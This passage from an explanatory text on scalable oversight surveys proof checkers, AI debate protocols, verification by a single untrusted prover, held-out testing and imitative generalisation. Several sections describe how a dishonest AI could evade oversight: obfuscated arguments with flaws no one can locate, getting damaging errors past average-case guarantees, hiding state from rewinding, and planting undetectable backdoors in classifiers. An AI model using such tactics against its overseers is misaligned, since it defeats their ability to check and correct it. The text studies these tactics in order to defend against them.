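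Kong and colleagues trained their own checker and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if all eight runs did. A single run accepted 81 percent of valid proofs and 23 percent of flawed ones. If the runs had made mistakes independently, all eight would have accepted only 19 percent of the valid proofs and almost none of the flawed ones. Instead, they accepted 79 percent of the valid proofs and 15 percent of the flawed ones. The extra runs caught some of the flawed proofs that a single run would have accepted, but they mostly repeated the first run's mistakes.

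Asking a checker several different questions seems to work better. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, noticed that a small model would sometimes invent the justification that a proof lacked and then pass the proof. They turned this habit into a test by telling the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Their full method makes twelve calls to the model, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one set of olympiad proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, which was better than the frontier models in the study. (Balanced accuracy is the plain average of a checker's accuracy on valid and on flawed proofs.)

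So a weaker model can sometimes check as well as a stronger one if someone finds the right questions for it. But ability still matters. Kong and colleagues compared eleven models on 31 doctoral-level problems and found that those better at writing proofs were also much better at rejecting flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

Most of the errors in these tests were unintentional. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead planted subtle errors in correct solutions to six olympiad problems, which gave them 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same grade 58 percent of the time and were within one point 85 percent of the time. None of the 20 models tested matched the experts' agreement. But the planted errors were designed to lower the grade by a certain number of points, not to get past a particular checker.

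### Making each step account for every change

In the hospital argument, an overseer could approve every line and still overlook the booster pump. Theoria, a system built by Saldivar and Slivinski, is designed to expose missing premises like this. One model answers a question, and another rewrites the answer as a series of states, each listing what has been established and what remains to be found. Each step from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other models then judge whether the justification supports everything that changed between the two states, and they can reject a step even if the new state is true.

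For the hospital, the state before line 4 contains the 6 bar, the 30 metres and the rule about height. The next state adds "at most 3 bar at the hospital", justified by the computation 6 − 30/10 = 3. The computation supports the number, but the step also assumes, without justification, that nothing raises the pressure on the way. A careful judge should therefore reject the step until the argument adds "there is no booster pump" as a separate step with its own justification. If the problem doesn't mention boosters, the reasoner has to find a source for that claim.

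Saldivar and Slivinski tested this on 95 arguments from 15 fields, each with one planted error. Theoria's judges caught 90 of the errors, while the same model caught 79 when it read each argument as a whole. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, where Theoria's judges caught 29 out of 32 and the whole-argument judge caught 20. Theoria's judges also caught all 20 fabricated citations, while the whole-argument judge caught 18. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. The designers had predicted this, because these errors are just as visible in ordinary prose.

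On 185 difficult expert questions, Theoria approved 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. Two models that simply scored each answer were about as reliable, with 97 and 98 correct among their 105 most confident choices. However, the three methods tended to fail on different questions. Accepting an answer when at least two of them approved it gave 102 correct out of 109.

The drawback was a large number of false objections. The solver had been right on 58 of the 80 answers that Theoria declined. The format also suits some subjects poorly. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, Theoria approved all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry.

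The rewriting can also introduce mistakes. If the first state changes "at most" to "at least", the conclusion can be wrong even when every later step is justified. Even a sound rewrite doesn't show that the solver reached its answer by those steps. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that nobody has yet tested Theoria against a reasoner trained to fool its judges.

### When a cheap check should hand over to an expensive one

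An overseer with a fast but unreliable checker can save a slower check, such as an hour of an expert's time, for the answers that need it. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out which answers those are. Their fast checker gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. They first assume that the score is calibrated, so that, for example, 80 percent of the answers that score 0.8 are right. The best policy is then to accept answers that score above an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one and send the rest to the slower check.

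Suppose an engineer's inspection costs £100, acting on a wrong conclusion costs £2,000 and discarding a right one costs £500. For an answer with score w, accepting it loses £2,000 × (1 − w) on average, and rejecting it loses £500 × w. The cheapest policy is to accept answers that score above 0.95, reject those below 0.2 and call the engineer for those in between.

Calibration alone doesn't make a quick check useful. If 70 percent of answers are right, a check that gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but the engineer still has to inspect them all. The check saves the engineer work only if it often gives scores near 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

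The overseer rarely knows whether the scores are calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as results come in from the strong check. It also sends a few randomly chosen answers with confident scores to the strong check. Without these spot checks, an overseer who accepted every answer above 0.95 would never find out that the weak check had started giving high scores to wrong answers.

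The algorithm was tested on small sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time. When every digit got the strong check, which takes more resources, the model solved 44.2 percent of the puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The selective policy solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, and the weak check alone solved 33.6 percent. On the hardest mathematics problems, the weak check's scores were less decisive, so the policy avoided a smaller share of the strong checks. It reached 60 percent accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8.

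The algorithm keeps the share of wrong answers that it accepts close to a limit the overseer chooses, whatever order the questions come in. But the guarantee covers only the average, so a selective reasoner can try to get its most damaging errors accepted.

### Explanations that win trust without helping anyone check

When the overseer is a person, a written argument can also do harm. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an AI system's explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the system's answer, so spelling out the system's reasoning is not enough. They use this to explain why many experiments had found that explanations did not help people and AI systems make better decisions together. They also argue that most decision tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

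Mazes are an exception. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 participants worked on mazes with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Checking whether a marked route hits a wall is much easier than solving a large maze. When the mazes were hard, people who got an explanation accepted wrong advice less often than people who got only the answer. The difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake also affected how often people accepted wrong advice. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it.

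When an answer remains hard to check, an explanation may only make it more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission test questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The explanation "Pressure falls with height, and the hospital is high up" gives the hospital's engineer a reason to agree with the AI system but no figure to check. The five numbered lines are much better, because the engineer can check the pressures and the height. But they leave out the booster pump, and an engineer who has confirmed every figure may feel less need to walk up the hill and look for one.

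## Arguments too long for the overseer to read

The hospital's engineer could read all five lines of the boiler argument, but an AI system that has rewritten a utility's control software may need a million lines to show that the new version is safe. Nobody has time to check them all, so the overseer has to judge the whole argument from a small part of it. Many proposals use a second AI system to choose that part, because a random choice is a poor one when a single mistake can ruin the conclusion.

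### Splitting a claim until one step is left

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In a recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the opponent picks one to dispute. The first debater must then split that subclaim, and so on until the judge has a single step to decide. The literature usually calls the debaters Alice and Bob, and they can be people or AI systems.

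One example in the 2018 paper is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16. There are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Bob knows it.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
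| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Bob could have found the extra prime wherever she put it, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its two halves must be wrong too, and he can dispute that half in the next round. If she had told the truth, every count he disputed would have been correct. The judge only had to check four additions and one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all the primes of up to 100 digits would take 333 rounds.

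Ordinary questions can work the same way. When a judge asks where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide only one question about passports, without reading a full list of each place's pros and cons.

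### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computer takes. Counting the primes up to a given number is in PSPACE, because a computer can go through the numbers one by one and store only the current number and the running total. The computer would have enough memory to do this for a 100-digit number, even though it would never finish.

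The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem can be restated as a game in which two players take turns and a judge can quickly tell who won. The player with the right answer always has a winning strategy.

Debate can check far more than certificates can. For example, there is no known short certificate for the report that no pumping schedule keeps the electricity bill under a certain amount. In a debate, Bob can refute the report by producing a schedule that does, and if a perfect debater can't produce one, none exists.

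The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, but a real Bob may fail to find a schedule that exists. For real systems, the case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether this is true in a particular setting.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows how debate can work without unlimited computing power for a narrower set of problems. Alice writes out her whole argument, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments is the same for a million steps as for a thousand. Bob can find any mistake by redoing the steps himself, which takes little more work than solving the problem.

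Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and people may disagree about what counts as one. So she states what share of human raters would see a flaw in a given study, say three quarters. If Bob objects, a panel of raters looks at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to the share she stated.

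This works only if small errors in these estimates can't add up to a different final answer. The number of judgments grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly such errors can shift the result. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. The theorem is about how this number grows, and a practical protocol would need much smaller constants.

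A second limitation is that Alice has to write out an argument in which a person could check every step. The online essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument may be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. Suppose the system solves a problem in 1,000 steps using shortcuts it has learned, and each shortcut takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument then has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write down her 1,000 steps, Bob would pick one, and she would expand only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But Bob has to know which shortcut is wrong before seeing any of them justified.

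### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this problem came up when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found ways to block several other dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant, so a new rule let the opponent question a copy of the debater, and the copy didn't know which part of the argument was in dispute. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can feasibly locate.

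Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, so the debater opposing the argument can only guess. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 950 to have a 95 percent chance.

A judge who refused every argument of this sort would also reject honest ones, because they can look the same. A sound 1,000-step argument always passes 20 random checks, and the flawed one passes 98 percent of the time. A judge who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 50.5 percent confident that an argument is sound after it passes. Bob's testimony doesn't help either. If the argument is flawed, an honest Bob says it contains a mistake he can't find, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument.

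Barnes and Christiano describe how to make such arguments. A debater with a doubtful answer picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the answer follows from this subclaim, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, a false answer rests on a large number of plausible subclaims, some of them false, and the debater need not know which ones are false.

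Factoring is a cleaner example. Quick tests can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors. Suppose both debaters have run such a test on the product of two very large primes. Alice still claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that each range contains no factor. At most two of these 1,000 claims are false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest argument. They could find no such difference in the physics debates.

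*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a way for Bob to test whether Alice is bluffing. He multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer, so he can expose a wrong reply. If the copy admits that it can't tell, Alice presumably couldn't tell about her own 1,000 ranges either. The test works only if Bob can make up a similar problem whose answer he knows. The essay shows that he sometimes can't, because for certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, it is hard to produce even one with a known answer.

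Honest debaters often can't avoid the problem by giving a shorter argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably 90 percent sure of something yet unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check. Part of the expert's confidence may come from experience, which the next chapter covers. The argument the expert writes for the judge then differs from the expert's own reasons, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a flaw in it.

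### Letting the opponent be unsure

In the debates so far, Bob loses if he can't say where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that he can give probabilities instead. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
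3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Bob's new figures imply a probability for the claim. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new figures in the scoring.

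Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have a 1 in 10 chance of picking the false one, and his chance of doing so three rounds in a row would be 1 in 1,000. In this debate, he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each subclaim then has a 90 percent probability of being true and the main claim has a probability of 0, and these probabilities are consistent.

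Alice can still pick a subclaim and say that 90 percent is too low. If a human then judges it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. The soundness theorem generalises this. For any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low with only a limited amount of computing power beyond hers, but that amount grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, the bound in the proof includes a factor of about a billion.

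Bob can use the same trick against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that one of them is false and that he doesn't know which. He is then completely wrong about the main claim, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points, which leaves Alice little to win. To rule this out, the theorem requires the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ therefore means a more stable argument.

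If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, and if it needs all 600 of its steps, ρ is 600. Suppose instead that 600 studies have tested a drug and 400 of them found that it works. The majority disappears only if at least 100 of those 400 are wrong. If a random 100 are wrong, each of the 400 has a 25 percent chance of being one of them, so ρ is 1/0.25 = 4. It would still be 4 with 6,000 studies split in the same proportion.

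An honest Alice can guarantee herself a positive average reward against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly. A dishonest Alice has no such guarantee, whether or not her argument is stable. An unstable argument can therefore lead the protocol to reject a true claim, but it doesn't help a false one. Soundness holds only on average over the questions asked, so a dishonest Alice could still do well on a few very important ones.

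The first version of the paper, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) posted in June 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three later co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Does it solve the original problem?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the Alignment Forum. Beth Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should be a "substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. In her view, a judge can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is keeping the honest arguments that look the same. She thought the new protocol still failed on the examples in her original post.

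Barnes seems to be right about this, and the later correction doesn't affect her point. Brown-Cohen and Irving had written that they hadn't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and Irving agreed with her reply. They did show that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth. Barnes thought it plausible that her human debaters would have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

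Someone then has to judge whether the evidence is independent, which can be difficult. When Kong and colleagues ran their proof checker eight times on each proof, the extra runs mostly repeated the first run's mistakes.

The protocol also assumes that Alice and Bob are about equally capable. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He added that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

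### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the disputed computation is a circuit of about a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of one gate whose output he says is wrong. That number takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads it and three more bits, the gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave for it, which makes 23 bits in total. If Alice wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 outputs 1, she loses.

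The judge's procedure for deciding a debate is also a computation, so the debaters can argue about it in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They give a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question. That is close to the minimum, and some problems may need more. If the judge's procedure takes n³ gates for a question of n bits, the bound for a million-bit question is 63 bits.

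Both numbers are tiny, but the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A judge who reads 23 bits out of a million depends entirely on Bob to point to the right gate.

### One prover and no opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of which argues for the truth. They ask what a verifier can do with a single untrusted prover. An earlier result shows that no efficient method works for every computation that relies on outside judgments. If a computation's output depends on every judgment, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore focus on robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small share of the judgments change.

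Suppose an AI system goes through 10,000 pump records, predicts for each one whether a human inspector would call the pump worn, and reports that most of the pumps are worn. Suppose also that this conclusion can be false only if more than 500 of the predictions are wrong. If it is false, an inspector who checks 40 records at random will miss every error at most 13 percent of the time, and one who checks 120 will miss every error at most about 0.2 percent of the time.

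Random checks are useless if the prover can change its answers after learning which ones will be checked. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of all its answers, so it can't change them later. It also proves that these answers lead to the reported result. The verifier chooses which answers to check only after both steps.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) replace the fingerprint with rewinding in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. An overseer who controls the machine running an AI system can save the system's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one. The system doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

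Guan and colleagues tested this on computations that called a simple image classifier up to 67 million times. The verifier called it a median of about 76 times. The verifier was faster than the whole computation only when the computation made about seven million calls or more. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the overseer doesn't rewind, such as a file on another machine.

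These methods only work on robust arguments, so they don't help with a 1,000-step argument that a single flaw can ruin. But if the argument is a deduction and someone can translate it into Lean, Lean's kernel will check every step.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

The theorems above treat human judgments as the standard of correctness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for a person who sometimes gets a check wrong. The paper treats the person's dialogue with one model as an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before deciding whether to believe it.

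In the paper's main example, a conference organiser checks a model's claim that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, then draws one at random and asks the model for the records that show it is met. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check finds it with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

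On its own, this is a slow way to check a schedule. With 20 requirements, the organiser would need 59 random draws to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent, even if they made no mistakes. Checking each requirement once would be quicker and would leave no risk.

Random checks are much more powerful when each one depends on the whole answer. Suppose a model multiplies two square tables of numbers, A and B, and outputs C as the product. In Freivalds' check, the overseer picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five independent checks at most 1 time in 32. For tables with 100 rows and columns, multiplying A by B directly takes a million multiplications, while one check takes at most 30,000.

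Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with redoing the multiplication by hand, assuming the same total effort and certain rates of human error. The risk of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3 percent with the five checks and 6.2 percent with the direct method. But each additional check is another chance to reject a correct product by mistake, so the five checks are guaranteed to accept a correct product at least 91 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the direct method. Nobody has measured the human error rates, and the simulations that accompany the theory used a second model in place of a person.

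### Someone has to describe the computation

All of these methods need someone who can describe the computation or break the claim into parts. The conference organiser has to know what a schedule without conflicts requires. In a recursive debate, Alice has to find subclaims that together establish her claim. Chen and colleagues' verifier has an exact description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it.

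Chen and colleagues name the case where the verifier has no such description as an open problem. It arises whenever people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves. The pump operator who receives a score of 0.93 from a neural network is in a similar position because the score comes with no subclaims to dispute.

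## Induction from many cases

An overseer can check some conclusions without splitting them into parts. Suppose an AI system uses ten years of sensor data to produce a rule that predicts from a pump's readings whether the pump will fail within three months. Even if the rule is a neural network that no operator could follow, the operator can apply it to past pumps whose data was held back from the system, and count how often it is wrong. Statisticians call this held-out testing.

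This is induction in Peirce's later sense, the testing of a hypothesis. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) gives the example of someone who sees 99 white swans and then a black one, and so weakens "all swans are white" to "almost all swans are white".

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the rule gets 300 out of 300 held-out pumps right. A rule with a true error rate of 1 percent would have a 4.9 percent chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰), and a rule with a higher error rate would have a smaller chance. The operator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. After n cases without a mistake, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

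Most rules make some mistakes, and then the operator wants to estimate how many. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of cases that is always enough:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, n is ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 cases are enough. If the rule is wrong on 74 of them, its true error rate is probably between 5 and 15 percent. A margin of half a percentage point would take 100 times as many cases.

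Neither calculation depends on how complicated the rule is or whether the operator understands it. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that if some rule in a class is nearly always right, the number of cases needed to learn a rule grows without limit as the class gets richer, but the number needed to test a proposed rule stays the same.

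A rule can have a low error rate and still miss many failures. If 2 percent of pumps fail in any three months, a rule could miss half of those failures and be wrong only 1 percent of the time. An operator who cares about missed failures should also test the rule on several hundred pumps that failed.

The calculations also rest on three assumptions:

- The cases are fresh. If the system tries 100 independent rules on the same 300 pumps, each with a true error rate of 1 percent, at least one will get a perfect score 99 percent of the time. The operator can allow for this by using 757 pumps, and every tenfold increase in the number of rules adds only about 229 more.
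- The cases are a random sample of those the rule will face. A log that covers only pumps the mechanics had already come to repair fails this condition, and so do 300 readings from one pump.
- The future is like the past. If the utility switches to a new model of pump next year, the old test may say little about it.

### Rules that agree on every past case

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why past data can't settle the last assumption. He made up the word "grue". Suppose an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first examined in 2031.

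Goodman argued that the second rule can't be dismissed as contrived for mentioning a date, because which rule mentions a date depends on the words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word that mentions a date. His solution was to prefer the words people have long used to make predictions. Since the emeralds fit both rules, this preference comes from the people choosing between them.

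Learned rules can diverge like this without anyone arranging it. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, imagines a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow. A neural network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white. Both rules label every photo correctly, so both would pass a held-out test on photos from the same set. They would give different answers for a photo of a husky on grass.

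### A rule built to pass the test

A selective reasoner can deliberately build a rule that diverges. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

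One way to do this is with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company takes an ordinary classifier and adds a step that checks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of the application. If there is one, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a bank that can only submit applications and see the results has no feasible way to find even one where the modified classifier and the original give different answers, whether it tests 300 applications or 300 million.

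The bank might spot the extra step if it could inspect the classifier itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore give a second construction, for a training method that starts from random numbers. The company runs the method faithfully on the right data, but picks "random" numbers with a hidden pattern. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient program can tell the result from a clean classifier, even when given all its weights and training data. The AI-discovered quantum algorithm for lattice problems may make that assumption less safe.

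The bank can defend itself in other ways. It could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the company ran the training correctly, but this is much harder if the bank is paying the company for its expertise. It could add random noise to each application to disrupt the hidden signal, but it would need to know roughly how large a change the backdoor uses. Training the classifier a little more may not help, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that signature backdoors can survive it.

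A more common attack is easier to undo. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attacks in which the model learns the secret trigger rule for a backdoor only through the labels of its training examples. If the model can learn the rule from 5,000 labelled examples, a defender with 5,000 such examples can recover it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which may be hard to get. The result also doesn't cover the 2022 constructions, because they don't work through labels.

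### Checking a rule with its maker's help

A second difficulty arises when no rule is perfect. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1 million for a model that is 80 percent accurate. Testing on held-out data can confirm the 80 percent but can't show whether a much better model was possible. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues study how an untrusted prover can help a verifier answer this question.

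Suppose every candidate rule has the form "the pump will fail if its vibration is above t", and the AI system proposes 4 millimetres per second for t. This rule is wrong on 20 percent of pumps. The system claims that 10 percent of all pumps vibrate less than 4 and fail anyway, and another 10 percent vibrate more than 4 and don't fail. Any lower threshold is wrong about every pump in the second group, and any higher one is wrong about every pump in the first. So if the claim is true, every threshold is wrong on at least 10 percent of pumps, and the proposed one makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best. The operator can check both percentages on a random sample without trying any other threshold.

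If the rule has a separate threshold for each of d pump models, the system supplies d such pairs of groups. A statistical test can check all the pairs together with a number of cases that grows with √d, while the number needed to learn the thresholds grows with d. With 10,000 models and a margin of 10 percentage points, the bound Shafer gives for checking is about 32,000 cases, ignoring constant factors. The standard bound for learning, which Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues state, is a million.

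The saving depends on the class of rules. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct another class for which checking takes about as many cases as learning, whatever help the prover gives. According to Shafer, the number of cases needed for checking grows at least as fast as √d for every class, where d is now a standard measure of how rich the class is.

The prover can also do experiments that the verifier can't. In another protocol from the 2020 paper, the verifier sees only random cases, but the prover can look up the right label for any case it likes. The verifier sends the prover a list of cases to look up, including some whose labels the verifier already knows. The prover doesn't know which ones those are, so it risks getting caught if it lies.

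These protocols don't catch backdoors, because they only certify a rule's average error rate. The bank's classifier could pass them all, since it is as accurate as one without a backdoor.

### Putting the pattern into words

Barnes has argued that debate probably suits knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning better than knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. Suppose a debater that has learned from data on a million pumps predicts that another pump will fail. It has no short chain of steps to show the judge. The debaters could argue about the data instead, but Barnes points out that some branches of the debate might then have to be as large as the whole dataset.

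Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a remedy, which Barnes calls imitative generalisation. The AI system has to put what it learns from the data into notes that people can read and use. For the pumps, it would work like this:

1. The system drafts some notes, Z, about what makes pumps fail.
2. People judge how plausible the notes are before considering the data. This is the prior.
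3. People take the notes as given and judge how likely various outcomes are for individual pumps in the log. A model learns to imitate these judgments, so that it can do the same for a million pumps.
4. The system searches for the notes with the highest score, which is log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(outcome | readings, Z). The sum covers every pump in the log.
5. People use the winning notes to make predictions for a random sample of new pumps. A model learns to imitate them and handles the rest.

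The people therefore decide how to apply what they learned from the old pumps to the new ones. The models only have to imitate those decisions on more cases of the same kind.

In Barnes's example, people would find the description of a wolf-like dog far more plausible than the rule about white pixels, so the description would score higher if both fit the photos equally well. But a large dataset can outweigh the prior. If people think the description is 10,000 times as plausible, this adds only ln(10,000) = 9.2 to its score. The white-pixel rule would still score higher if it made the correct label 1 percent more probable than the description did on each of 1,000 photos, because that would add 1,000 × ln(1.01) = 9.95 to the rule's score.

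Barnes describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts for the best one is hard, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes asks how notes could help a person understand protein folding. The notes might instead be a neural network with labels that explain its parts, but the labels could be wrong. Labelling the part that detects snow as a husky detector would not change the network's performance on the original photos.

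The notes may also be too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggested that people could consult them through debate, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. In a later comment, he said the notes might have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network to compete with ordinary training.

Even if the method works, it only controls average quality. A commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked Christiano about a model that learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions. If the model gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N), it has about a 90 percent chance of giving none during training and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that such rare failures need a separate solution.

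Readable rules do work well when the pattern is simple. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose short programs that might have produced the labels in a set of examples. They then kept the program that made the fewest errors on held-out examples. This often recovered the exact rule from 200 examples. When the hidden rule was whether a number is prime, the model first proposed rules based on the digits and eventually proposed a standard test for primes. Neural networks trained on the same tasks often fit their training examples but failed on longer inputs. A person can also read the program and judge whether its rule makes sense.

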